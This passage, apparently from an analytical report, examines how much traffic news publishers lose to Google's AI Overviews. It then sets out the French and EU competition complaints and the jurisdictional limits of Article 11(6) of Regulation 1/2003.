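|---|---|---|
| Clicks on ordinary results to outside sites, per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches that ended without such a click | 73% | 54% |

The earlier example of two newspapers used this 39.8% fall in clicks. On searches that triggered no Overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the Overviews caused the difference. In the second row, more than half of searches ended without a click even though Google's summary was missing, so statistics on "zero-click" searches call for caution.

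The loss was concentrated in informational searches, which made up 71% of the total. The researchers found no clear effect when people were looking for a particular site or wanted to buy something, though they had fewer of these searches to study. People using AI Mode clicked through to outside sites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 for ordinary Google across all searches. Many participants in the AI Mode group dropped out or bypassed the extension, so Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory.

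The study's main weakness for the French dispute is its sample, which included no phones and no French users. The researchers also counted clicks to all websites without reporting news sites separately.

### Comparisons without random assignment

Most other studies compare searches that produced an Overview with searches that did not. SISTRIX, a company that sells search data, analysed more than 100 million German keywords and found Overviews on about 20% of them. Users clicked the first ordinary result 27% of the time without an Overview and 11% with one. According to mind Media's *AI Overviews en France* (2026), the chance of a click on any ordinary result fell from 57% to 33%. SISTRIX estimated that websites in Germany lose 265 million clicks a month to Overviews.

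Ahrefs, which also sells search data, estimated in April 2025 that an Overview reduced clicks on the first result by 34.5%. It compared 300,000 keywords, which according to Pubstack were informational searches with an Overview and similar ones without. In a second study, in February 2026, Ahrefs estimated the reduction at 58%, close to the German figure of 59% (16 points out of 27). Both companies measured clicks on the top result, which loses the most, so their figures should be higher than an average for the whole page.

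*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) followed 900 American adults throughout March 2025. The participants clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. Searches that produce an Overview differ from those that don't, and some would have brought few clicks anyway. The researchers tried to allow for this by controlling for the length and form of the query and each person's habits, and the gap remained. They collected the results pages in April, up to six weeks after the searches, so they must have been wrong about whether some searches had produced an Overview. Errors of that kind usually make a difference look smaller than it is.

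A comparison over time can mix the effect of Overviews with that of other changes. Seer Interactive found that, among 42 client organisations, the click rate on ordinary results fell by 61% between June 2024 and September 2025 for searches with Overviews. But the click rate on advertisements for the same searches fell by 68%, and Overviews had no measurable effect on advertisements in the experiment, so something else was probably reducing clicks as well.

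### From one search to a site's whole audience

These percentages measure the fall in clicks on affected searches, not in a site's total traffic. Multiplying that fall by the share of search clicks that those searches would have supplied gives the fall in all search clicks. For the first result in Germany, that is 59% of 20%, or about 12%. Multiplying again by search's share of all visits gives the fall in the site's total traffic. The last column below assumes that search supplies half of all visits, which is Dreyfus's estimate for large news sites.

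| Basis | Searches affected | Fall in clicks on those searches | Fall in all search clicks | Fall in all visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First result, Germany | 20% | 59% | 12% | 6% |
| All ordinary results, Germany | 20% | 42% | 8% | 4% |
| American experiment | 41% | 40% | 16% | 8% |

The calculation assumes that, without Overviews, affected searches would have brought as many clicks as the rest. That was nearly true in the April draft of the experiment, where people who saw no Overviews made 0.61 outside clicks on affected searches and 0.66 on others. It also assumes that Overviews don't change how often people search, and that the site appears equally often in both kinds of search. The German rows also assume that the share of searches with an Overview equals the share of keywords with one, which is 20%. SISTRIX counted each keyword equally, whether ten people or a million typed it,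 so the actual share of searches could be higher or lower.

The 16% can be checked against the experiment. Across all searches in the April draft, people averaged 0.52 outside clicks per search with Overviews and 0.64 without, a fall of 19%. Part of that gap comes from searches that had no Overview in either group, where the small difference was probably due to chance. Among participants who stayed for the full two weeks, the control group averaged about 51 outside clicks each, and hiding Overviews added 7.6 per person on the affected searches. By that count, Overviews took about 13% of the clicks people would otherwise have made.

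All of these estimates are far below Arcom's 33–38%. At the experiment's rate of loss, Overviews would need to appear on more than 80% of searches to reduce search traffic by a third. Even at the rate for the first result in Germany, they would need to appear on 56%. Arcom's range is therefore plausible as a loss per affected search, but too high as a loss across all search traffic unless it includes other causes.

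### Why news may lose less

The Swiss newspaper *Le Temps* has tracked Overviews over a longer period. After they launched in Switzerland in March 2025, its staff checked which of the paper's most productive search queries triggered one. Bérengère Farcot, its head of marketing and audience, told mind Media that by the summer of 2026, Overviews appeared for about 13.5% of news queries, 17% of queries about services and other lasting topics, and under 3% of searches for the newspaper itself. The share for news is almost the same as the 13.7% that Xu and colleagues found for trending American searches.

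When an Overview appeared on a news query, the click rate fell from 7.2% to 4.3%, a 40% drop. Yet the site's traffic stayed at about 15 million page views a month.

These two findings are compatible. A 40% loss on 13.5% of news queries is about 5% of the clicks from news searches, if each query counts equally. Google supplies nearly 70% of the paper's traffic, but most of that comes from the Discover feed, so ordinary search supplies at most 35%. If all search traffic fell by 5%, the site would lose less than 2% of its visits, too little to notice among normal monthly changes. Farcot said growth in Discover had made up for the loss.

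French publishers may be in a similar position. Virginie Clève, a digital consultant who works with several French media groups, told mind Media that Discover now supplies 75–90% of editorial sites' traffic from Google. If so, ordinary search matters much less to them than the studies from the 2020 case implied, and Dreyfus's "half" probably includes Discover. But much more of their traffic would quickly be exposed to summaries if Google added them to Discover in France, as it has in the United States.

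### What news sites have lost so far

Chartbeat's data cover 2,756 news sites, 797 of them American. Google search traffic to these sites fell 33% in the year to November 2025, but that period began in the month of the American presidential election. Between May 2023 and November 2025, the fall was only 21%, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Search traffic must therefore have been about 18% higher in November 2024 than in May 2023, so some of the later fall was a return from a peak. Nic Newman of the Reuters Institute, which published the data, wrote that "it is not clear how much of this is down to AI overviews".

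Smaller sites lost a larger share of their search traffic. Between March 2024 and March 2026, search traffic fell by 60% for sites with 1,000–10,000 page views a day and by 22% for those with more than 100,000. According to Chartbeat, average total page views fell by just 6% between 2024 and 2025, since readers also arrived through apps, newsletters and direct visits.

British publishers expect further losses. In *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* (July 2026), Richard Reeves of the Association of Online Publishers wrote that search traffic to eight leading publishers would halve by the third quarter of 2027. This is a projection, and the association represents those publishers.

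### French data since July 2026

Ahrefs compared traffic to 963 websites in the 28 days before the French launch and the nine days after it. DualMedia's *AI Overviews: French media traffic declines* (2026) reports that clicks fell by 8.8% at the median site, and by 12.3% for sites with .fr addresses. Click rates fell by 5.7% overall, but by 23.1% at sites where more than a fifth of queries triggered an Overview. The larger fall at more exposed sites is consistent with Overviews being the cause. However, nine days at the end of July is a very short test, and the sample was not limited to news sites.

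DualMedia also reported that French general-news sites had about 22% fewer visits in September 2026 than a year earlier. Ten of the twelve months in between came before Overviews launched, so the figure is weak evidence of their effect.

*Quel impact des IA Google sur le trafic des sites d'information ?* (Smyrnaios, 2026) offers a more informative comparison, using monthly traffic estimates for seven French and six British general-news sites. Britain already had Overviews, so a sudden fall in France alone would have suggested that the French launch was the cause. Smyrnaios found a steep general decline in both countries but no sudden drop specific to France. With thirteen sites and monthly figures, he could easily have missed a loss of a few per cent.

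Florent Rimbert, the alliance's head of digital development, said first reports also showed no massive impact, though the alliance had no combined figures. He noted that Overviews appeared mostly for lasting topics and that a Google anti-spam update in August made some sites' figures harder to interpret. The body that certifies French press audiences saw no collapse in August either, but it cannot link visits to a particular Google feature.

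Dreyfus reported no sudden fall in traffic at *Le Monde*, whose apps supplied 36% of the group's traffic in August. He said other European publishers had told him that news held up fairly well, while some health, food and motoring content lost up to half its audience. This is second-hand, but it fits a test of 25,000 Google France queries by the firm The Black Room, described by Eugène (2026) for *Blog du Modérateur*. In that test, celebrity and women's magazines were cited more than any other press titles, and Wikipedia was cited more than all French titles together.

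The French evidence does not yet support a claim that general newspapers have lost a third of their search traffic to AI answers. This lack of evidence would weaken a request for urgent orders. Some publishers, particularly those that depend on publishing practical advice, could have lost much more traffic than *Le Monde*.

### Google's objections

Google disputes most of this research. Liz Reid, its head of Search, wrote that outside studies "inaccurately suggest dramatic declines in aggregate traffic", as Digiday reported. Google also criticised the Pew Research Center study by Chapekis and colleagues for "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

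Both objections have some merit. The Pew study collected results pages late, which was a flaw, and readers can mistake a loss per affected search for a loss across all traffic. But neither objection explains the result of the experiment, which randomly assigned who saw an Overview. Google could still argue that paid desktop users in America are unrepresentative. A more representative sample might change the size of the effect, but it probably wouldn't eliminate it.

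Google says the total number of clicks it sends to websites is "relatively stable", and critics complain that it has not published the figures, according to Press Gazette. News sites could lose readers even if the total is stable, because clicks can move to forums and video sites, and the total can grow with the number of people who use Google. The participants in the experiment did not search noticeably more when they saw Overviews, though that estimate was imprecise. Their total outside clicks on the affected searches clearly fell.

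Google also argues that the remaining clicks are worth more. Reid has called them "higher-quality clicks", meaning that Overviews answer idle questions and the people who still click are more interested. Agarwal and Sen tested this in the revised version of their experiment. They measured how often people returned to the results with the back button, how often they left a site within ten seconds without doing anything else, and how long they stayed. None of these measures differed meaningfully between people who saw Overviews and people who did not. If Overviews had mainly removed careless clicks, the remaining visits should have been longer.

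The experiment did not measure purchases or subscriptions, however, and subscription data give Google some support. The analytics company Piano found that media sites' search traffic fell by 36% in 2025, but that revenue from new subscriptions per search visitor rose by 31%. The lost visitors were therefore less valuable on average. Piano could not separate the effect of Overviews from that of price rises or stricter paywalls, which would also raise revenue per visitor.

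### From lost clicks to lost revenue

Piano also reported a 16% fall in revenue, which seems to cover only those search visitors. If 64% of them remain and each brings in 31% more, revenue is about 84% of what it was. Total audience fell by 9%. A publisher therefore can't claim that its income fell by the same percentage as its clicks.

Advertising revenue follows visits fairly closely. A hypothetical newspaper earns €4 million a year from online advertising and €6 million from digital subscriptions. If half its visits come from search and it loses 12% of those, its total visits fall by 6%. At the same revenue per visit, it loses about €240,000 in advertising, or 2.4% of its online income.

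The effect on subscriptions is harder to calculate and slower to appear. Existing subscribers keep paying, so a newspaper that attracts fewer new readers may see little change for months. *Le Monde* gained 24,000 subscribers in July and another 24,000 in August, but Dreyfus did not attribute them to any source of traffic.

Subscription sales can also fall while traffic stays stable. Dreyfus said that visitors from ChatGPT subscribed at 260 times the rate of visitors from Discover, which suggests that Discover readers very rarely subscribe. He gave no rate for Google Search. If search visitors subscribe more often than Discover visitors, a newspaper that replaces search traffic with Discover traffic, as *Le Temps* has partly done, could keep its page views but sell fewer subscriptions. *Le Temps* has seen no visible effect on its advertising revenue, but Farcot gave no figures for subscriptions.

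Publishers sometimes cite layoffs as evidence of the damage from AI summaries. Business Insider cut 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. But Google didn't launch AI Overviews in the United States until the spring of 2024, about two years into that period.

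## The European Commission's investigation and the second French complaint

Lost traffic was also a main grievance when publishers first took AI Overviews to the European Commission, a year before the feature reached France. The Independent Publishers Alliance, a non-profit group, filed the complaint on 30 June 2025, as Jacobs reported in *Google's AI Overviews hit by EU antitrust complaint from independent publishers*. Its co-signatories were the Movement for an Open Web, whose members include publishers and digital advertisers, and Foxglove, a British non-profit legal group. The three groups asked for interim measures to prevent irreparable harm. Britain's CMA confirmed that it had received a similar complaint.

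The complainants wrote that publishers could not refuse AI summaries or AI training "without losing their ability to appear in Google's general search results page", as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025). That was slightly overstated, because publishers could already use the nosnippet tag to keep their text out of the summaries, though this also removed their extracts from search results. Google replied that it sent billions of clicks to websites every day and that claims about lost traffic often relied on "highly incomplete and skewed data".

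### The investigation of December 2025

On 9 December 2025 the Commission opened a formal investigation, case AT.40983, into whether Google had abused a dominant position under Article 102. According to the Commission's *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*, Google may have imposed unfair terms on publishers and video creators. It may also have given itself privileged access to their content, which would put rival AI developers at a disadvantage.

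The Commission is examining how far Google builds AI Overviews and AI Mode on publishers' content without "appropriate compensation", and whether publishers can refuse without losing access to Google Search. The rest of the case concerns YouTube, where anyone who uploads a video must let Google use it for purposes that include AI training. Google does not pay creators for this, and YouTube's rules forbid rival developers from training on the same videos.

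The investigation covers web publishers in general, so a recipe site with no neighbouring right could benefit as much as a newspaper. It could also cover AI answers that only restate facts, since a dominant company's terms can be unfair even when it infringes no copyright. But the Commission would then have to explain why Google owes compensation for material that, on Advocate General Szpunar's test, it may use without permission. The Commission would not face that difficulty with the complaint that publishers had no workable way to refuse such use.

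In February 2026 the European Publishers Council, a Brussels-based association, filed its own complaint in support of the investigation. The council objects to Google's use of journalism both to train AI and to generate AI answers. It also treats breaches of the neighbouring right as a sign of abuse, much as the Autorité did when it accused Google of circumventing the 2019 law. The council wants publishers to have real control over AI uses, information about those uses and their effect on traffic, and a licensing system with fair payment. Its chairman, Christian Van Thillo, argued for quick action because "no amount of money can restore lost audiences".

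The European Publishers Council's *The AI Complaint* states that fewer than 5% of queries in interfaces like AI Mode lead to a click on a website. This is hard to reconcile with Agarwal and Sen's exploratory result for AI Mode, an average of 0.36 outside clicks per search. The council's estimate that traffic falls by more than 30% on affected queries is much more consistent with the experiment.

The council also argues that Google has largely avoided the licensing deals that other AI companies have signed. This is less true in France, where Google already pays many publishers under the neighbouring right.

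### Google's proposal and the publishers' response

Google responded to the concern about refusal with the exclusion setting, which it announced on 3 June 2026, the day of the British order. It proposed to the Commission that publishers could leave AI search without affecting their ranking, Foo reported in *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*. Sites that leave "will not receive traffic or impressions from our generative AI features", Google wrote in the announcement, quoted in EMARKETER's *Google's UK-forced AI toggle gives publishers an opt-out without penalty*.

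In July the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about the proposal, asking whether they would use the setting, what would influence that decision, and what they thought of Google's plan to combine AI Overviews and AI Mode into one AI search. According to The Capitol Forum's *EU Deepens Google AI Search Probe with New Questions on Media Opt-Out* (2026), the Commission also asked whether Google's AI features credit publishers accurately. An opt-out would not help with inaccurate credit unless the publisher left altogether.

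Replies were due by 28 August, but Google did not finish introducing the setting worldwide until 31 August. Some publishers therefore had to predict how they would use a setting they had never tried. In France, some newspapers may have waited almost six weeks after the launch to get it.

The Commission does not appear to have published the replies, but publishers' comments elsewhere suggest their likely objections. Chris Dicker, who runs Candr Media Group, told Digiday that Google might later add its Discover feed to the same setting, knowing that many publishers rely on Discover too heavily to leave it.

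Digiday's *Google’s forced AI opt out* reported two other comments, both on the earlier British proposal. Sajeeda Merali of the Professional Publishers Association said AI Overviews would still replace clicks and publishers also needed a clear model for licensing. Iacob Gammeltoft of News Media Europe said Google generally ignored publishers' opt-outs and used their content "even behind paywalls". If he is right, the Commission would need independent checks on the new setting, such as those the monitoring trustee carries out in France.

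Even a reliable setting would not settle the question of compensation, and it would not help YouTube creators. The Commission might decide that publishers who can opt out can negotiate their own price, though the earlier example of two newspapers suggests that the setting gives them little bargaining power. Foo reported that the publishers' feedback could determine the outcome of the case, and that Google could face a large fine if its proposal was inadequate.

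As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have charged Google, accepted the proposal or ordered interim measures. It moved faster against Meta, which had barred rival AI services from WhatsApp. It opened that case five days before the Google one and imposed interim measures on 9 June 2026, as noted in the Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026). Meta's rivals stood to lose access to WhatsApp altogether, which is easier to present as urgent than publishers' gradual loss of readers.

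### The five French associations' complaint

The CPA, FNPS, GESTE, SEPM and SPIIL announced their complaint in a statement dated 29 October 2026, which GESTE posted the next day. Rijo reported that they described themselves as the largest coalition of French website publishers ever in a case before the EU's competition authority. The SEPM represents 80 companies with 500 print magazines and 220 online titles, and the SPIIL represents 250 companies.

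The five groups want the Commission to use French evidence in its open investigation. Their file combines material gathered from French publishers since the July launch with an analysis of Google's conduct. They accuse Google of using their content on unfair terms and favouring its own services, according to Position Zéro. They also say publishers depend on Google's search engine but have no effective control over the AI features that may replace visits to their sites.

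The groups have not published the complaint, and their statement contains no traffic figures, so outsiders can't judge how large the reported losses of traffic and subscriptions are. Subscription figures would be particularly useful to the Commission, because the public studies of French sites have mainly measured visits and clicks.

The complaint carries out a plan that three of the groups, the CPA, GESTE and the SPIIL, announced on the day of the French launch. In their July statement, published by GESTE, they promised to measure the effect on audiences, document the economic damage and prepare "graduated" collective responses. They called on Google to clarify its terms immediately and to agree with publishers on a fair framework for using their content. They wrote that the new exclusion setting was only a partial answer.

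The July statement cited Agarwal and Sen's experiment as evidence of harm. Noëlla Boullay of the CPA also cited Ahrefs' figure of 58%, which applies only to the top result on searches that show an Overview. Laure de Lataillade, GESTE's managing director, was more conciliatory than Boullay and said the features could work for users if Google respected publishers' content and business models.

The October statement lists concerns but does not specify remedies, so the July demands are the best public guide to what the groups want.

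| | The alliance | The five associations |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The Autorité | The European Commission |
| Legal basis | Google's 2022 commitments, which rest on the neighbouring right | EU competition law; the public statement cites no article, but the investigation is under Article 102 |
| Who could benefit | French press publishers and news agencies | Potentially web publishers across the EU |
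| Main demand | Good-faith talks, authorisation and dedicated payment | Transparency, control and fair terms of use |
| Maximum fine | 10% of worldwide turnover | 10% of worldwide turnover |

The choice of regulator partly reflects each group's membership. The 2022 commitments protect only publishers and agencies that hold the neighbouring right, so they offer little to the CPA's marketing businesses or the music platforms in GESTE. Magazine publishers can rely on the commitments, so they had more choice.

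The two camps show little sign of a rift. GESTE's president, Bertrand Gié, is an executive at the Figaro group, which the alliance's president runs. Publishers may have wanted a case before both the Commission and the Autorité, although the Commission's case could restrict what the Autorité can do.

### When Brussels takes over a case

The Commission and national authorities can both enforce Article 102. Under Article 11(6) of Regulation 1/2003, the EU regulation on enforcing competition law, national authorities lose their power to apply EU competition rules to a practice once the Commission opens proceedings on it. When the Commission opened the Google case, it notified the national authorities of the case and restated this rule.

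The rule applies only when the Commission and a national authority are handling the same case, which the EU's Court of Justice has defined narrowly. Setari and Siragusa, in *Competition Stories*, trace that definition to a 2021 judgment on the telephone company Slovak Telekom. The Commission was investigating the company over broadband when the Slovak authority fined it €17.5 million over telephone services and slower internet connections. The court held that the Slovak authority had kept its powers because the two cases concerned different markets.

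The Commission can also leave a country out of its investigation. It excluded Italy from a case against Amazon in 2020 because the Italian authority was already investigating the same conduct, and it did the same in the WhatsApp case. When it opened a case on Google's advertising technology without excluding Italy, the Italian authority closed its own investigation.

A new French case on whether AI Overviews are an abuse would probably overlap heavily with the Commission's.

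| Condition for the rule to apply | AI Overviews and AI Mode in France |
|---|---|
| Same company | Yes |
| Same conduct | Largely, since both cases would concern the use of publishers' content without fair payment or a real way to refuse |
| Same product market | Probably, if both authorities chose general search |
| Same territory | Probably, since the Commission's announcement excludes no country |
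| Same period | Disputed, since the French launch came seven months after the case opened |

The alliance's best argument against an overlap would be that the Commission opened its case before the features launched in France. Google would reply that the investigation covers a continuing practice that has since spread to France. The five associations may have strengthened that reply by asking the Commission to examine the French launch in the same case. If the Commission does so, the Autorité would probably have to leave any new Article 102 case to it.

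The same limit would apply to interim measures, because the Autorité must first identify a likely abuse. Relying only on French law would not easily avoid the problem. Wils explains in *The Obligation for the Competition Authorities of the EU Member States* that a national authority applying its own competition law must also apply EU law to any conduct that EU law covers. The Autorité would therefore have to apply the article it had lost the power to apply. EU law allows stricter national rules on the conduct of a single company, which may leave the Autorité a little room to act under French law.

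### Whether the 2022 commitments escape the rule

Article 11(6) probably does not prevent the Autorité from enforcing the commitments, at least for procedural breaches. The Autorité would be applying its 2022 decision and would not need to find a new abuse. Google's sending a publisher's data late or failing to explain an offer would also be different conduct from what the Commission is investigating. The Bard fine shows that the Autorité can enforce these commitments over an AI service, but it came before the Commission's case, so it does not show whether Article 11(6) would prevent enforcement now.

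Google could argue that the commitments exist only to resolve concerns under Article 102, and that enforcing them is another way of applying that article. The argument would be strongest if the Autorité ruled that Google paid too little for AI answers, because the Commission is also examining compensation. The Slovak Telekom and Amazon judgments do not resolve this question, since both concerned separate investigations into abuse. A French decision on missing information or an unexplained payment method would be less open to this argument.

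The Autorité has acted as though the commitments remain its responsibility. On 17 December 2025, eight days after the Commission opened its case, MLex reported that Cœuré's staff were examining whether Google was negotiating in good faith and being transparent about how it used news. The report is fairly good evidence of the Autorité's view, although it is brief and does not mention Article 11(6). Neither authority appears to have explained publicly how that rule affects the alliance's complaint.

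The Autorité de la concurrence has been more cautious on the wider question of AI and search. Its *Conversational agents* (2026) announced an inquiry in January into services such as ChatGPT and Gemini, but excluded their relationship with search engines. The final opinion, issued five days before the French launch, repeated the exclusion without giving a reason. It did warn that an AI agent's single answer could undermine websites that depend on advertising or subscriptions.

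The Autorité may have left search out because the Commission was already investigating it. Article 11(6) did not require the omission, however, because a sector opinion does not decide whether a company has broken Article 102.

The Commission's case could also delay an appeal in France. National courts must avoid competition rulings that would conflict with a decision the Commission is considering. If Google challenged a French fine over AI Overviews, the Paris court of appeal might have to wait for the Commission's decision on any issue the two cases shared. The Commission has no deadline, so the wait could outlast the first term of the commitments.

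Renewing the commitments could raise the same problem if the Autorité tried to add terms for AI Overviews, because Google could object that this required a new assessment under Article 102. Extending the present commitments for ordinary search results should not conflict with the Commission's investigation, which is about AI.
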